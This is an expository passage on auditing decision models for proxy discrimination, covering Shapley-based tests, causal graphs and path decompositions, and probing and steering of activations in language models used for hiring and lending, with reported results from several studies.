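*Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding the protected attribute to the inputs and looking at its Shapley value can miss differences between groups, with either kind of Shapley value. Suppose an input is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, and the model returns it unchanged. One group consists of the people with −2 or 2, and the other of those with −1 or 1. The attribute's Shapley value is always zero because both groups have an average score of zero, even though the first group gets all the highest and lowest scores.

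Mougan and colleagues instead calculate the Shapley values of the other inputs for each person, then train a classifier to predict the person's group from those values. They judge the classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance.

| What the classifier receives | AUC if the lender uses postcode and income | AUC if the lender uses income only |
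|---|---|---|
| The inputs | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The decisions | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| The Shapley values | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The inputs reveal group membership whichever rule the lender uses, but the Shapley values reveal it only when the model uses postcode. The Shapley values can also expose proxies whose effects cancel out in the model's predictions. Mougan and colleagues prove that if the Shapley values reveal nothing about group membership, neither do the predictions, but the reverse does not hold. In their comparisons of pairs of racial groups in US census survey data, Shapley values predicted race better than the model's income predictions did. Education stood out as a proxy, while hours worked mattered less.

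However, the AUC does not show how much a model uses a proxy. If a lender's score gave applicants from North a bonus of a thousandth of a point, the Shapley values for postcode would be tiny, but they would predict group membership as well as before. Many models are therefore likely to fail the test even though their use of a proxy hardly matters.

The test can also miss a serious case, such as the masked redlining in the previous section. That lender approves keen applicants from white postcodes and reluctant ones from Black postcodes. If the groups are the same size, neither postcode nor keenness affects the chance of approval by itself, so the Shapley formula divides the credit for each decision equally between them. Each input gets +25 points for every approved applicant and −25 for every refused one. Because the lender approves half of each group, the Shapley values are distributed identically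 in both groups, and the test misses a proxy that the program search would find.

### Explanations that guarantee a decision

A logical explanation is a minimal set of facts about a person that guarantees the decision, and it does not assign each fact a share of that decision. Sonna and Grastien find one by going through the person's facts in turn and dropping each fact if the remaining ones still guarantee the same outcome. They also supply background knowledge, a list of combinations of facts that never occur among real people, so that an explanation only has to hold for people who could exist.

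Background knowledge raises the loyalty-card problem again. Without it, the explanation for approving a low-income applicant in North is that they live in North. Once the auditor adds the rule that everyone with a red card lives in North, the card also guarantees approval. If the procedure considers postcode first, it drops postcode and keeps the card, so the explanation mentions only the card, which the model ignores.

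In Sonna and Grastien's example of the single man borrowing to buy a car, the method classifies the decision as biased because the explanation fits only men. But women who are not single and have the same age, savings and loan-length categories also get a favourable rating, so Sonna and Grastien judge the decision fair. They conclude that equal treatment may sometimes require explanations that differ by gender. The example uses only ten yes-or-no facts and a single-layer neural network. The method would also find no proxy in the invented lender's decisions, because a fifth of group B lives in North, so "lives in North" applies to both groups.

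### When methods disagree

The loyalty card example shows why two correct calculations can differ, and similar disagreements occur in models trained on real data. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, applied SHAP and LIME to a credit model trained on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the original model's outputs for similar, artificially altered records. The two methods shared eight of their top ten inputs, but only one of their top three. The rank correlation for the eight shared inputs was 0.43, which was not statistically significant. LIME's most important input, owning a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. Some of this disagreement may be noise, since Pratama and Tseng ran SHAP on 100 applicants and LIME on 50.

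Even the direction of an effect could be unclear. Income's Shapley value had the same sign for only 53% of applicants, so no general statement about whether income raised or lowered predicted risk would be reliable. This inconsistency need not be an error, because the effect of income may depend on the size of the loan.

Prior default ranked sixteenth of 17 inputs, although it was one of the strongest in a simpler logistic regression. Pratama and Tseng explain that the loan grade, which ranked second, already reflected an applicant's credit history. An explanation based on the top inputs would therefore omit prior defaults, even though they affected the decision through the grade. An explanation could omit a proxy for race in the same way if the proxy was already part of a composite score.

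Different ways of calculating SHAP values can also disagree. *XALIGN* (2026) compared explanations of a model trained on German credit data. TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for decision trees, and LIME both found positive effects for the youngest applicants and negative effects for several older age groups. KernelSHAP, which works with any model, did not fully confirm this pattern. Age is a protected attribute in many countries, so the choice of software could change an auditor's conclusion about discrimination.

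Even a single method can give conflicting attributions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies SHAP to different models that make the same predictions and finds disagreement about which inputs matter. A firm that replaced its model with one that makes the same decisions could therefore get a different list of suspected proxies.

*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreements between methods on a single model to how they handle interactions, where one input's effect depends on another, and dependence between the inputs themselves. It looks for subgroups in which both effects are small and the methods agree. The invented lender's applicants divide naturally by income, because postcode alone decides the outcome for low-income applicants and has no effect for high-income ones. Among low-income applicants, the lender approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B, a gap of 60 percentage points,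 twice the overall gap.

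## Tracing proxies with causal graphs

The two car insurers described earlier charged identical prices, but claims were higher in South because of group membership in one case and dangerous roads in the other. A causal graph is a diagram of assumptions about such causes. Each variable is a point, with arrows to the variables it directly affects. For the insurer that infers group membership, arrows run from group to postcode and from group to claims. For the other insurer, an arrow runs from postcode to claims.

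### Setting everyone's postcode

The invented lender's graph has arrows from group to postcode, from postcode to the decision, and from income to the decision. The first arrow is an assumption, which might hold if landlords in North discriminate against group B.

An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and deletes the arrows pointing into it, because its usual causes no longer determine it. The arrows leaving it stay in place. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes interventions with a "do-operator". Under do(postcode = North), all 1,000 applicants live in North and the lender approves 100% of them. Under do(postcode = South), it approves only the 50% with high incomes.

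These are also the approval rates among people who already live in North and South, but only because income in this example is unrelated to group and postcode. Suppose instead that the lender approves people on income alone, and that 75% of group A and 25% of group B have high incomes wherever they live. The lender would then approve 65% of North's residents and 35% of South's. Moving everyone to either postcode would leave the overall rate at 50%, so postcode has no effect on the decision despite the 30-point difference in approval rates.

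Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, define proxy discrimination using interventions. A model is free of it if the distribution of the model's outputs is the same whichever value one gives the proxy:

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)) for all p and p′

R is the model's output and P is the proxy. The original lender fails this test because 100% and 50% differ, while the lender that uses only income passes. Kilbertus and colleagues intervene on the proxy because it is hard to say what changing a person's race would mean, and no randomised trial could assign race. Changing a name or a postcode is easier to imagine.

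Deleting the proxy from the inputs guarantees a pass only if the proxy does not affect the remaining inputs. Otherwise, the model may have to use the proxy to avoid proxy discrimination. Suppose living in North raises a person's annual income by 10,000, because better jobs are nearby, and a model scores people on income alone. Moving people to North would then raise their scores. To cancel this effect, the model must receive the postcode and subtract 10,000 from the income of everyone in North.

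The correct adjustment subtracts the postcode's effect on income, which can differ from the average income gap between postcodes. Suppose members of A also earn 10,000 more than members of B wherever they live. North has 60 percentage points more members of A, which adds 6,000 to the 10,000 effect of living there, so its residents earn 16,000 more on average. Subtracting the full 16,000 would overcorrect, and moving someone to North would lower their score by the equivalent of 6,000.

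### Which paths to forbid

This definition permits any influence of the protected attribute on the decision unless it passes through a variable labelled a proxy. Kilbertus and colleagues also define "unresolved discrimination", a stricter test that forbids any influence unless it passes through a "resolving variable", meaning one that the attribute affects in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. Suppose race affects how long people stay at one address, and nobody has labelled length of residence as either a proxy or a resolving variable. A model that uses it passes the proxy test but fails the stricter one.

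The standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) recounts that the university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. Women more often applied to departments that were harder to get into, and within departments the gap disappeared. If department choice is accepted as a resolving variable, there is no unresolved discrimination, but someone who thinks that women's choices reflect earlier unfairness may not accept it as one.

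The stricter test is also harder to satisfy. If an input carries both acceptable and unacceptable influences, the model generally needs the protected attribute as an input to cancel only the unacceptable part. US law on disparate treatment may forbid using the attribute this way.

Kilbertus and colleagues assume that a proxy is always an effect of the protected attribute. Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, object that parents' religion is a good proxy for a person's religion but is one of its causes. They would treat the causes of protected attributes as protected too. A harder case is a bank whose model learns from social media which religious holidays an applicant celebrates. Religion affects which holidays people celebrate, but the bank's model contains no arrow between the two, and its designers may not know that it uses the holidays.

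Chockler and Halpern therefore want a regulator to supply the causal graph, decide which inputs the bank may use even though they correlate with a protected attribute, and check whether the other inputs give any further information about that attribute. For that check, a causal audit still needs the association tests described earlier, including tests of combinations of inputs.

### An input with almost no coefficient

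Weerts and colleagues describe a linear model that selects applicants for a software engineering job. The model gives a large coefficient to years of programming experience and a coefficient near zero to degree subject. But degree subject affects years of experience, because software engineering students program during their studies, while most other applicants start after they graduate.

Suppose each year of experience adds 10 points to the score, and studying software engineering gives people three more years of experience. Changing only the degree subject in an applicant's file would barely alter the score, but if the applicant had actually studied software engineering, the extra experience would have raised it by 30 points. If degree subject is a proxy for gender, the model could therefore fail Kilbertus and colleagues' test because of an input it hardly uses.

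Permutation importance and interventional Shapley values change the inputs in an applicant's file, so they would assign almost no importance to degree subject. Kilbertus and colleagues' intervention instead changes a fact about the applicant and lets its consequences reach the other inputs. This better shows how a person's degree affects their chances, but changing only the file better predicts what would happen if the employer deleted the input. Auditors who report "the effect of degree subject" need to specify which effect they measured.

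### When the correlation is a coincidence

A proxy can change a decision and harm a group even when its connection with the group is not why the model uses it. In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) reserve the term "proxy discrimination" for cases where the input's predictive power comes at least partly from the protected attribute.

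In one hypothetical example, a life insurer's model charges members of a Facebook group more. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which greatly increase the risk of certain cancers. Members are more likely than other people to have a family history of these cancers, so membership predicts claims by indicating genetic risk. The higher price also falls disproportionately on Black customers, but their race is not why membership is useful to the insurer.

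As an example of how to test this, suppose people with a BRCA variant cost 1,000 a year and everyone else costs 200, whatever their race. Also suppose half the group's members have a variant and almost nobody outside the group does.

| Average cost | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| All customers | 600 | about 200 |
| Customers with a variant | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Customers without a variant | 200 | 200 |
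| Black customers | 600 | about 200 |
| White customers | 600 | about 200 |

Once the insurer knows who has a variant, membership adds nothing to its predictions, so membership was a proxy for genetic information. Membership remains just as predictive when the insurer knows customers' race, so Prince and Schwarcz would call the effect on Black customers disparate impact but not proxy discrimination by race. Their conclusion assumes that factors such as income and access to healthcare explain any racial difference in life expectancy. If race still predicted claims after the insurer accounted for those factors, membership might be partly a proxy for race too.

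By the same definition, the car insurer that infers group membership discriminates by proxy, and the one that responds to dangerous roads does not.

Prince and Schwarcz add that the remedy depends on why the protected attribute predicts the outcome. If a job requires tall people, a model without data on height or sex might infer applicants' sex from their Netflix viewing. Giving the model their heights would make that inference unnecessary. Sex also predicts car-insurance claims, partly because young women tend to drive more carefully than young men. Care is difficult to measure, but devices that record sudden braking may eventually make sex less useful as a predictor. No other data can replace a genetic test for Huntington's disease, because nearly everyone with the mutation develops the disease. A model barred from using the test result will rely on substitutes, such as visits to a support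 group's website.

These mechanisms usually occur together. For example, sex predicts life expectancy through smoking, hormones, and social roles that are hard to measure. Prince and Schwarcz acknowledge that proxy discrimination, as they define it, is extremely difficult to identify in practice.

### Dividing a gap by path

An auditor may object to some routes from race to a decision and accept others. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, illustrate this with college admissions. In their graph, race affects educational opportunities, which affect both a student's preparation for college and their test score. Preparation also affects the score. An admissions committee might accept the influence that passes through preparation but object to the part that reflects access to test coaching. A path-specific effect isolates the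 objectionable part:

1. Change the applicant's race and work out what educational opportunities they would have had.
2. Leave their preparation as it is.
3. Work out their test score from the new opportunities and the old preparation.
4. Give the committee that score together with the applicant's actual race, and see whether the decision changes.

In 2018 Zhang and Bareinboim used this idea to divide a whole group gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts. The direct part comes from an arrow between the protected attribute and the decision. The indirect part passes through mediators, which are variables that the attribute affects. The spurious part comes from common causes, called confounders, that make the attribute and the decision vary together. For the gap between groups A and B, one version of the formula is:

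direct = P(y if A, with B's mediators | B) − P(y | B)

indirect = P(y if A | B) − P(y if A, with B's mediators | B)

spurious = P(y | A) − P(y if A | B)

Here y is approval, and "| B" means "among actual members of B". The three parts add up to the gap.

The lender approves 60% of group B. The model doesn't receive group membership, so changing these applicants' group while keeping their postcodes has no effect, and the direct part is zero. If they had been in group A all along, 80% of them would live in North and the lender would approve 90%, so the indirect part is 30 points. The lender also approves 90% of the actual members of group A, so the spurious part is zero.

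This calculation assumes that group affects postcode. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) point out that location and a protected attribute can be correlated without either causing the other. For instance, China's one-child policy mainly affected cities and shifted their sex ratio towards males. If something similar links group and postcode in the lender's data, changing applicants' group would not change their postcodes, and all 30 points would be spurious.

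If the direct and indirect effects interact, their shares also depend on whether the mediators are changed first. Plečko and Bareinboim average the results from the two orders, much as Shapley values average over orderings of the inputs.

A decomposition can reveal effects that cancel out. In Plečko and Bareinboim's constructed example, women score higher than men of the same age on an accountancy test, but older candidates also score higher, and women tend to leave the profession younger. The overall gap is zero because an indirect effect of 14 points offsets a spurious effect of the same size. Plečko and Bareinboim consider this acceptable if women leave by choice for other careers, but perhaps unfair if bad treatment drives them out. The decomposition does not distinguish these explanations.

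*Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) applies this kind of analysis to the Adult dataset, treating education as a confounder and weekly working hours as a mediator. The gap between men and women in the chance of earning more than $50,000 was about 19 percentage points, and the direct effect accounted for about 16 of those points.

The 16-point direct effect is the effect of sex on income that does not pass through working hours, the one mediator in the graph, so it does not measure unequal pay for the same work. If sex affects occupation and occupation affects income, that influence is part of the direct effect too. Treating education as a confounder also assumes that sex does not affect how much education people get. If it does, some of what the analysis counts as spurious is actually indirect.

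*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) proposes that the effect along any path not justified by business necessity should be zero. If a court applied this rule, an employer could reduce its liability by arguing for a different graph.

### The same data, different graphs

Kilbertus and colleagues prove that one generally cannot tell from data alone whether a model has unresolved discrimination. Their proof uses two artificial worlds, with numbers chosen so that both produce identical data and identical predictions. For example, suppose that in the first world, group affects savings and savings affect repayment, so the best prediction of repayment uses savings alone. In the second, group affects repayment directly and repayment affects a credit record, so the best prediction uses both group membership and the credit record. If savings are a resolving variable, only the second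 model has unresolved discrimination.

Even the correct graph may not be enough to answer questions about individuals. Plečko and Bareinboim construct two accounts of how a company sets salaries, with the same graph and the same data. In one, every woman would earn the same if she were a man, but in the other, many would not. They therefore measure effects on groups, and ask the analyst only to sort variables into confounders and mediators, without drawing every arrow between them. This requires fewer assumptions but does not eliminate them, as the handling of education in the Adult analysis shows.

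The auditor can also use sensitivity analysis, which varies a doubtful assumption to check whether the verdict changes. Suppose only a share, s, of the link between group and postcode is causal. The indirect part of the lender's gap is then 30 × s points, and the rest is spurious. If a regulator tolerates an indirect effect of up to 10 points, the lender exceeds the limit only if s is more than a third. The two sides can then argue about whether so large a share is plausible, and evidence of housing discrimination would be relevant.

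*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) takes a related approach, using race and a recidivism score as its example. Like Kallus and colleagues' method for missing data on race, it gives a range instead of a single figure, and the range may again be too wide to decide a case.

Some causal findings depend on fewer assumptions than others. Moving every applicant from South to North raises the lender's approval rate from 50% to 100% whether group affects postcode or just correlates with it, because the result depends only on what postcode affects. It therefore seems sensible for an auditor to start by intervening on the suspected proxy and to attempt a full decomposition only if the case requires one.

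### Whether race can be a cause

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject drawing any causal arrows from race or sex. Causal graphs rely on modularity, the assumption that one causal mechanism can change while the others stay the same. They argue that this assumption fails for social categories because many supposed effects of race or sex are part of what those categories are.

They compare this with being Catholic. A graph might have arrows from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass and to believing that the Pope is infallible. Modularity implies that one could make all Catholics attend synagogue on Saturdays instead without changing the meaning of "Catholic" or its other effects. But these practices and beliefs help define Catholicism, so although an individual Catholic can skip Mass, changing the practice for everyone would change the category.

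They say the same of sex and department choice at Berkeley. The view of mathematics as a male subject is part of the social meaning of sex, they argue, so there is no separate "sex" whose direct effect a researcher could measure. Gamal's point that census takers used residence to decide people's race raises the same difficulty for an arrow from race to postcode.

Glymour and Glymour defended the opposite view in a 2014 commentary titled *Race and Sex Are Causes*. Pearl replies to general doubts about modularity that an intervention only has to be conceivable, since astronomers, for example, can reason about the moon's effect on the tides without being able to move the moon. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann answer that the difficulty is conceptual. They think removing the social meaning from sex is like removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule, which leaves something that is no longer water.

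A more practical reply is to study perceived race. As Nilforoshan and colleagues note, researchers can change only the name on a job application. This measures how an employer responds to a signal of race, without anyone imagining the applicant as a different person. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think most interpretations of such experiments repeat the same mistake, since a name matters to an employer because of everything people associate with the racial group it signals.

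Their objection is most damaging to decompositions, which require a clear boundary between race and its effects. It is less damaging to an intervention on postcode, because an auditor can observe that changing the postcode changes the decision without first having to settle what race is. But someone still has to justify calling the postcode a proxy for race.

### Causal rules for making decisions

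Using a causal definition of fairness to design a decision rule can have perverse results. Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 college applicants, where one racial group had fewer educational opportunities on average. They identified the best admissions policy under each of several causal definitions. In every case, another policy would have admitted more students from the disadvantaged group and produced more graduates.

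Two of the definitions, counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness, required a lottery in which every applicant has the same chance of admission. Under counterfactual fairness, changing applicants' race, with all its effects, must leave their chance of admission unchanged on average. Path-specific fairness was applied to the path through opportunities and test scores. Both require an applicant's chance to equal the average chance of the people they might have been in the other racial group. In the simulation, changing someone's race could lead to any test score, so that average includes everyone in the other group. For the applicant with the highest chance, the average can equal that chance only if everyone in the other group has it too. The same argument in reverse shows that everyone in the first group must also have it.

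If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race did not affect age, it could admit people by age but still not by test score. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that most of the definitions lead to inferior policies in almost any population. "Inferior" means that everyone who values graduation, and either values diversity or is neutral about it, would prefer some other policy. Some applicants or racial groups may be no worse off under the inferior policy.

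The lottery result depends on race affecting applicants' test scores by different amounts. If it lowered every affected applicant's score by the same amount, the college could satisfy path-specific fairness by using a lower threshold for that group. Some causal tests can also be passed without a lottery. In the original example, the lender that approves people on income alone passes Kilbertus and colleagues' test. The lottery result is an objection to imposing a fairness definition as a constraint, but an auditor can still use path-specific effects to find out how a gap arises.

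A decision-maker can also measure how much accuracy a model loses when each path is removed separately. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) does this for a model that sets the salaries of US government employees, using 2018 census data. Removing the indirect effect of gender reduced accuracy most, while removing the direct effect narrowed the gap most relative to the accuracy lost. This only partly answers Nilforoshan and colleagues, because accuracy is not the same as welfare. They would choose the policy with the best expected results, including any value placed on diversity, which requires estimating how each applicant would fare if admitted.

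## Finding proxies in neural networks and language models

Employers have begun to screen applicants with large language models, which are neural networks trained on text, and lenders are considering them. An auditor of such a model has no table of inputs to test because the application is text, and a first name, a college or a way of writing can reveal the applicant's race or sex. The model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of thousands of numbers, which a series of layers then updates. These numbers, called activations, are hard to interpret because a single one rarely means anything by itself. An auditor with a copy of the model can look for information about race in the activations, and one without a copy can still edit an application and see whether the decision changes.

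### Reading group membership from activations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the applicant from the activations. To train a linear probe, the auditor runs the model on applications from people whose group is known, records the activations h at one layer, and looks for weights w and a constant c that make

w · h + c

positive for one group and negative for the other. The auditor then checks the probe on new applications. The weights define a direction in the space of activations. A simpler way to find such a direction is to subtract one group's average activations from the other's.

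Suppose the invented lender replaces its program with a small neural network, and one layer holds two numbers for each applicant. The first is 1 for North and 0 for South, and the second is 1 for a high income and 0 for a low one. The next layer adds them and approves anyone whose total is above 0.6, which gives the same decisions as before. A probe that reads the first number will predict an applicant's group correctly 80% of the time.

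If the next layer ignores the first number and approves people on income alone, the probe will be right just as often, because later layers don't affect it. A successful probe shows that the network has information about group membership, which is proxy capacity, but not that the network uses it. An unsuccessful linear probe doesn't prove that the information is missing either. If a layer held two equal numbers for every member of A and two different ones for every member of B, the group would be obvious, but no linear probe could read it.

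### Changing activations

An auditor can test whether a network uses a proxy by changing the network's activations as it runs and observing the effect on the decision. This is an intervention, like those written with the do-operator, but it changes the network's internal state instead of a fact about the applicant.

Erasure removes the part of the activations that lies along the group direction. In the lender's network, this sets the first number to 0 for everyone. Approval then depends only on income, so the network approves 50% of each group and the 30-point gap disappears. In the network that ignores the first number, erasure doesn't change any decisions.

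Setting the number to 0 treats everyone as a resident of South, so overall approvals fall from 75% to 50%. Affine editing instead sets everyone's number to 0.5, the midpoint between the group averages of 0.8 and 0.2. Every low-income applicant then has a total of 0.5, and the network refuses them all. With a threshold of 0.4 instead of 0.6, the network would have made the same original decisions but would approve everybody after the edit. Removing a gap in this way can therefore raise or lower the approval rate, and the original decisions are not enough to predict which.

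Steering adds or subtracts a multiple of the difference between the group averages. Here the difference is 0.6, and subtracting it from the total for a low-income applicant in North lowers that total from 1 to 0.4, so the network refuses them. Large multiples are harder to interpret because they produce activations that no real application would.

An activation swap copies the group-related part of one applicant's activations into another's. If a low-income applicant in North receives the first number of someone in South, the network refuses the applicant. Datta and colleagues measured influence in much the same way by swapping the results of a step in a program. In a neural network, however, the auditor first has to find the right part of the activations to swap.

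### Race subspaces in admissions and hiring

In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) used swaps to find representations of race in two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B. They invented profiles of applicants to 20 universities and for 40 kinds of job. Each profile listed qualifications and a name typical of Asian, Black, Latino or White people, but did not mention race. Gemma admitted applicants with White names about 15 percentage points more often than those with Black names. LLaMA hired applicants with Asian names over 25 points more often than those with White names. Instructions not to discriminate were unreliable. Some increased the racial differences in Gemma's decisions, and others made it reject everyone.

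Nguyen and Tan then looked for a "race subspace", a set of directions that together carry race. For an application t and another application s, the swap is

H(t)′ = P⊥H(t) + P H(s)

where H is the activations at one layer, P keeps only the part inside the subspace and P⊥ keeps everything else. A computer adjusts the subspace until this swap has the same effect on the decision as putting the name from s on application t. On new pairs of applications, the swap produced the right decision up to 85% of the time for Gemma in admissions and 84% in hiring, compared with about 72% for LLaMA. Guessing would be right about half the time.

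Unlike a probe, this search uses the model's decisions, so it looks for information that the model acts on. But the subspace it finds may not isolate race. Gemma's subspace had 500 of the 2,048 available dimensions, and the search relied on changing names, so the subspace could also contain other things associated with a name, such as sex or social class.

Next, Nguyen and Tan replaced each applicant's activations in the subspace with the average across races. The table shows the share of applicants each model accepted before and after this edit.

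| | Asian | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, admissions, before | 58.0% | 49.8% | 51.8% | 62.0% |
| Gemma, admissions, after | 59.5% | 62.8% | 61.8% | 57.5% |
| LLaMA, hiring, before | 83.0% | 65.8% | 78.8% | 50.0% |
| LLaMA, hiring, after | 19.8% | 68.8% | 54.5% | 84.5% |

Gemma's gap between Black and White applicants reversed and shrank from 12 points to 5. LLaMA's gap between Asian and White applicants also reversed, but grew from 33 points to 65. When Nguyen and Tan removed 500 random dimensions from Gemma's activations as a comparison, Gemma rejected every applicant. A change in decisions after an edit is therefore weak evidence about race unless a similar edit elsewhere leaves the decisions unchanged.

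They also tested whether Gemma's subspace for admissions worked in other settings. It worked in hiring, where their measure of racial inequality fell from 7.3 to 2.7 on a scale of 0 to 50 and the acceptance rate rose by only 4 points. But when they presented the same admissions facts as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, the edit cut the acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. LLaMA's subspaces did not transfer to any new setting. An auditor who finds a race subspace with one prompt therefore needs to recheck it whenever the firm changes the prompt.

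### Realistic hiring prompts

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had more success with larger models. They gave models real résumés for information-technology jobs, changing only the name and pronouns, and always included an instruction not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the models treated demographic groups almost equally. Karvonen and Marks then added details an employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

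These details brought back gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points. With text from Meta's careers page, the gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they could answer only yes or no. Asking the models to reason first removed these gaps, but also asking for only the top 10% of candidates brought them back. The gaps always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused the gaps, but deleting it made little difference.

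They also tested a more familiar kind of proxy by removing names from the résumés and adding membership of a college's alumni network. Some candidates belonged to the network of a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) and others to that of a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, so removing names would not have been enough to prevent a racial gap.

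To reduce the gaps, Karvonen and Marks used affine editing on four open models. They found the race and sex directions by comparing average activations on a separate set of artificial decision problems. At every layer and every token, they then replaced the activations v with

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

for each direction u, where b is the midpoint between the two groups. The gaps fell to below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. The edit also reduced the college gap, although the directions came from problems that had nothing to do with colleges. This is their best evidence that the models were using college as a sign of race, since a college may also signal prestige or region.

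The edit also had side effects. It lowered scores on a general-knowledge test by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. With realistic prompts, it raised Gemma 3 12B's acceptance rate from 53.5% to 67.0% and lowered Mistral's from 39.7% to 32.9%. Karvonen and Marks attribute these changes mainly to the correction of the gaps, but that can't fully explain Gemma's increase. Even if the edit closed a 15-point gap, the largest they saw, entirely by accepting more of the less favoured group, the overall rate would rise by only 7.5 points.

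It isn't clear why these directions transferred between prompts when Nguyen and Tan's subspaces often did not. It could be because Karvonen and Marks used models several times larger, or because they edited one direction per attribute at every layer, while Nguyen and Tan edited hundreds of dimensions at one layer.

### Equal decisions with different activations

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, studied a model whose decisions showed almost no racial gap. They gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan and county, but one had a name associated with Black people and the other a name associated with White people. The model approved 27.1% of the applications with Black-associated names and 27.3% of those with White-associated names.

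The activations still differed between the two sets of applications. The average difference grew from almost nothing in the first layer to a length of about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. To find out whether this difference could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann steered 32 approved applications with White-associated names towards the average for Black-associated names. In layers 18 to 24 of the model's 48, adding 40 times the difference turned almost all the approvals into refusals.

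The average difference was about 1% of the size of the activations, so steering with 40 times that difference changed them by about 40% of their size, far more than changing a name would. Steering shows that the model's later layers can respond to this direction, but the nearly equal approval rates are better evidence of how the model treats ordinary applications, at least with this prompt.

Steering in the model's later layers had little effect, so Tripathy and Buckmann also took the difference from layer 46 and added it at layer 24. Adding ten times this difference flipped all 32 decisions. They conclude that the later layers still hold information that could affect decisions, although the model no longer uses it there. But the difference at layer 46 is much longer than the one at layer 24, so some of its extra effect may come from its length.

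They also compared names from the same racial group. The resulting difference vectors flipped far fewer decisions, which suggests that the original effect was not just a reaction to any change of name. But these vectors were also shorter than the original ones, so adding the same multiples of them made a smaller change. Random vectors of the same length as the originals would be a better comparison.

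Steering worked mainly in one direction. Moving applications with Black-associated names towards the White average changed few decisions, and no steering turned many refusals into approvals. In a second model, Qwen2.5 14B, the pattern was reversed, and decisions about applicants with Black-associated names were the easiest to flip. In a third, Llama 3.1 8B, steering disrupted the output too much to give reliable results. Tripathy and Buckmann also found that further training or a different prompt could make Gemma's decisions racially unequal, so they recommend testing both decisions and activations.

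Tripathy and Buckmann next tried to identify the race information using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few "features" from a long list. Ideally, each feature has a recognisable meaning, such as "mentions of California", so a person can tell what the activations contain. They used existing autoencoders with about 16,000 features at four layers of Gemma, and looked for features that differed between the paired applications after controlling for the financial details. The features that differed most had no apparent connection with race.

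Race may be spread over many features, or the list may have been too short to include it. Either way, an auditor who relied on the autoencoders would have missed information that steering could exploit. Karvonen and Marks had a more encouraging result. The gaps under realistic prompts tended to be larger in models where features related to race or sex had more influence on the answer to a simple prompt. Karvonen and Marks did not draw a firm conclusion, because they had few models and many ways to analyse them.

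### Editing the application

Many firms use commercial models through the internet and cannot see the activations. An auditor can still submit two versions of an application that differ in one respect. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this, including the choice of what to change:

1. A language model reads 30 applications and suggests factors that might influence a decision. For each factor it proposes one edit that strengthens it and one that weakens it. It does not see the audited model's decisions.
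2. Another model makes both edits to each application. A separate check discards factors whose edits often change something else that matters.
3. The audited model writes its reasoning and a decision for both versions.
4. A statistical test checks whether the decisions change more often in one direction than in the other.
5. Another model reads the reasoning wherever the decision changed. If more than 30% of these responses cite the factor as a reason, the method discards it, because the aim is to find factors that the reasoning leaves out.

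The statistical test is McNemar's test, which ignores pairs where both versions get the same decision. Let b be the number of pairs where the model accepts only the first version, and c the number where it accepts only the second. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, give a common form of the test:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

If the factor has no effect, b and c should be about equal, and χ² will exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. In Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage data, the model approved only the White-associated name in 12 pairs and only the Black-associated name in 10, so χ² is 0.05. Arcuschin and colleagues test dozens of factors per model, so they use a much stricter threshold than the usual 5%.

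Comparing b with c also deals with a problem specific to language models, which may give different answers to the same question. Random changes should occur in both directions about equally often, so they tend to cancel out in the test. But a single pair with different decisions proves very little, because the model might have changed its answer anyway.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B. The table shows how many models had a significant effect that their reasoning rarely cited, and the range of effects in percentage points.

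| Task | Applications | Favoured women | Favoured minority applicants | Other factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | 5 models (2.8–5.1) | 5 models (2.7–5.1) | Spanish fluency (1 model) |
| Loans | 2,500 | 5 models (1.5–2.8) | 2 models (2.0–6.0) | Good English (3 models), formal tone (2 models) |
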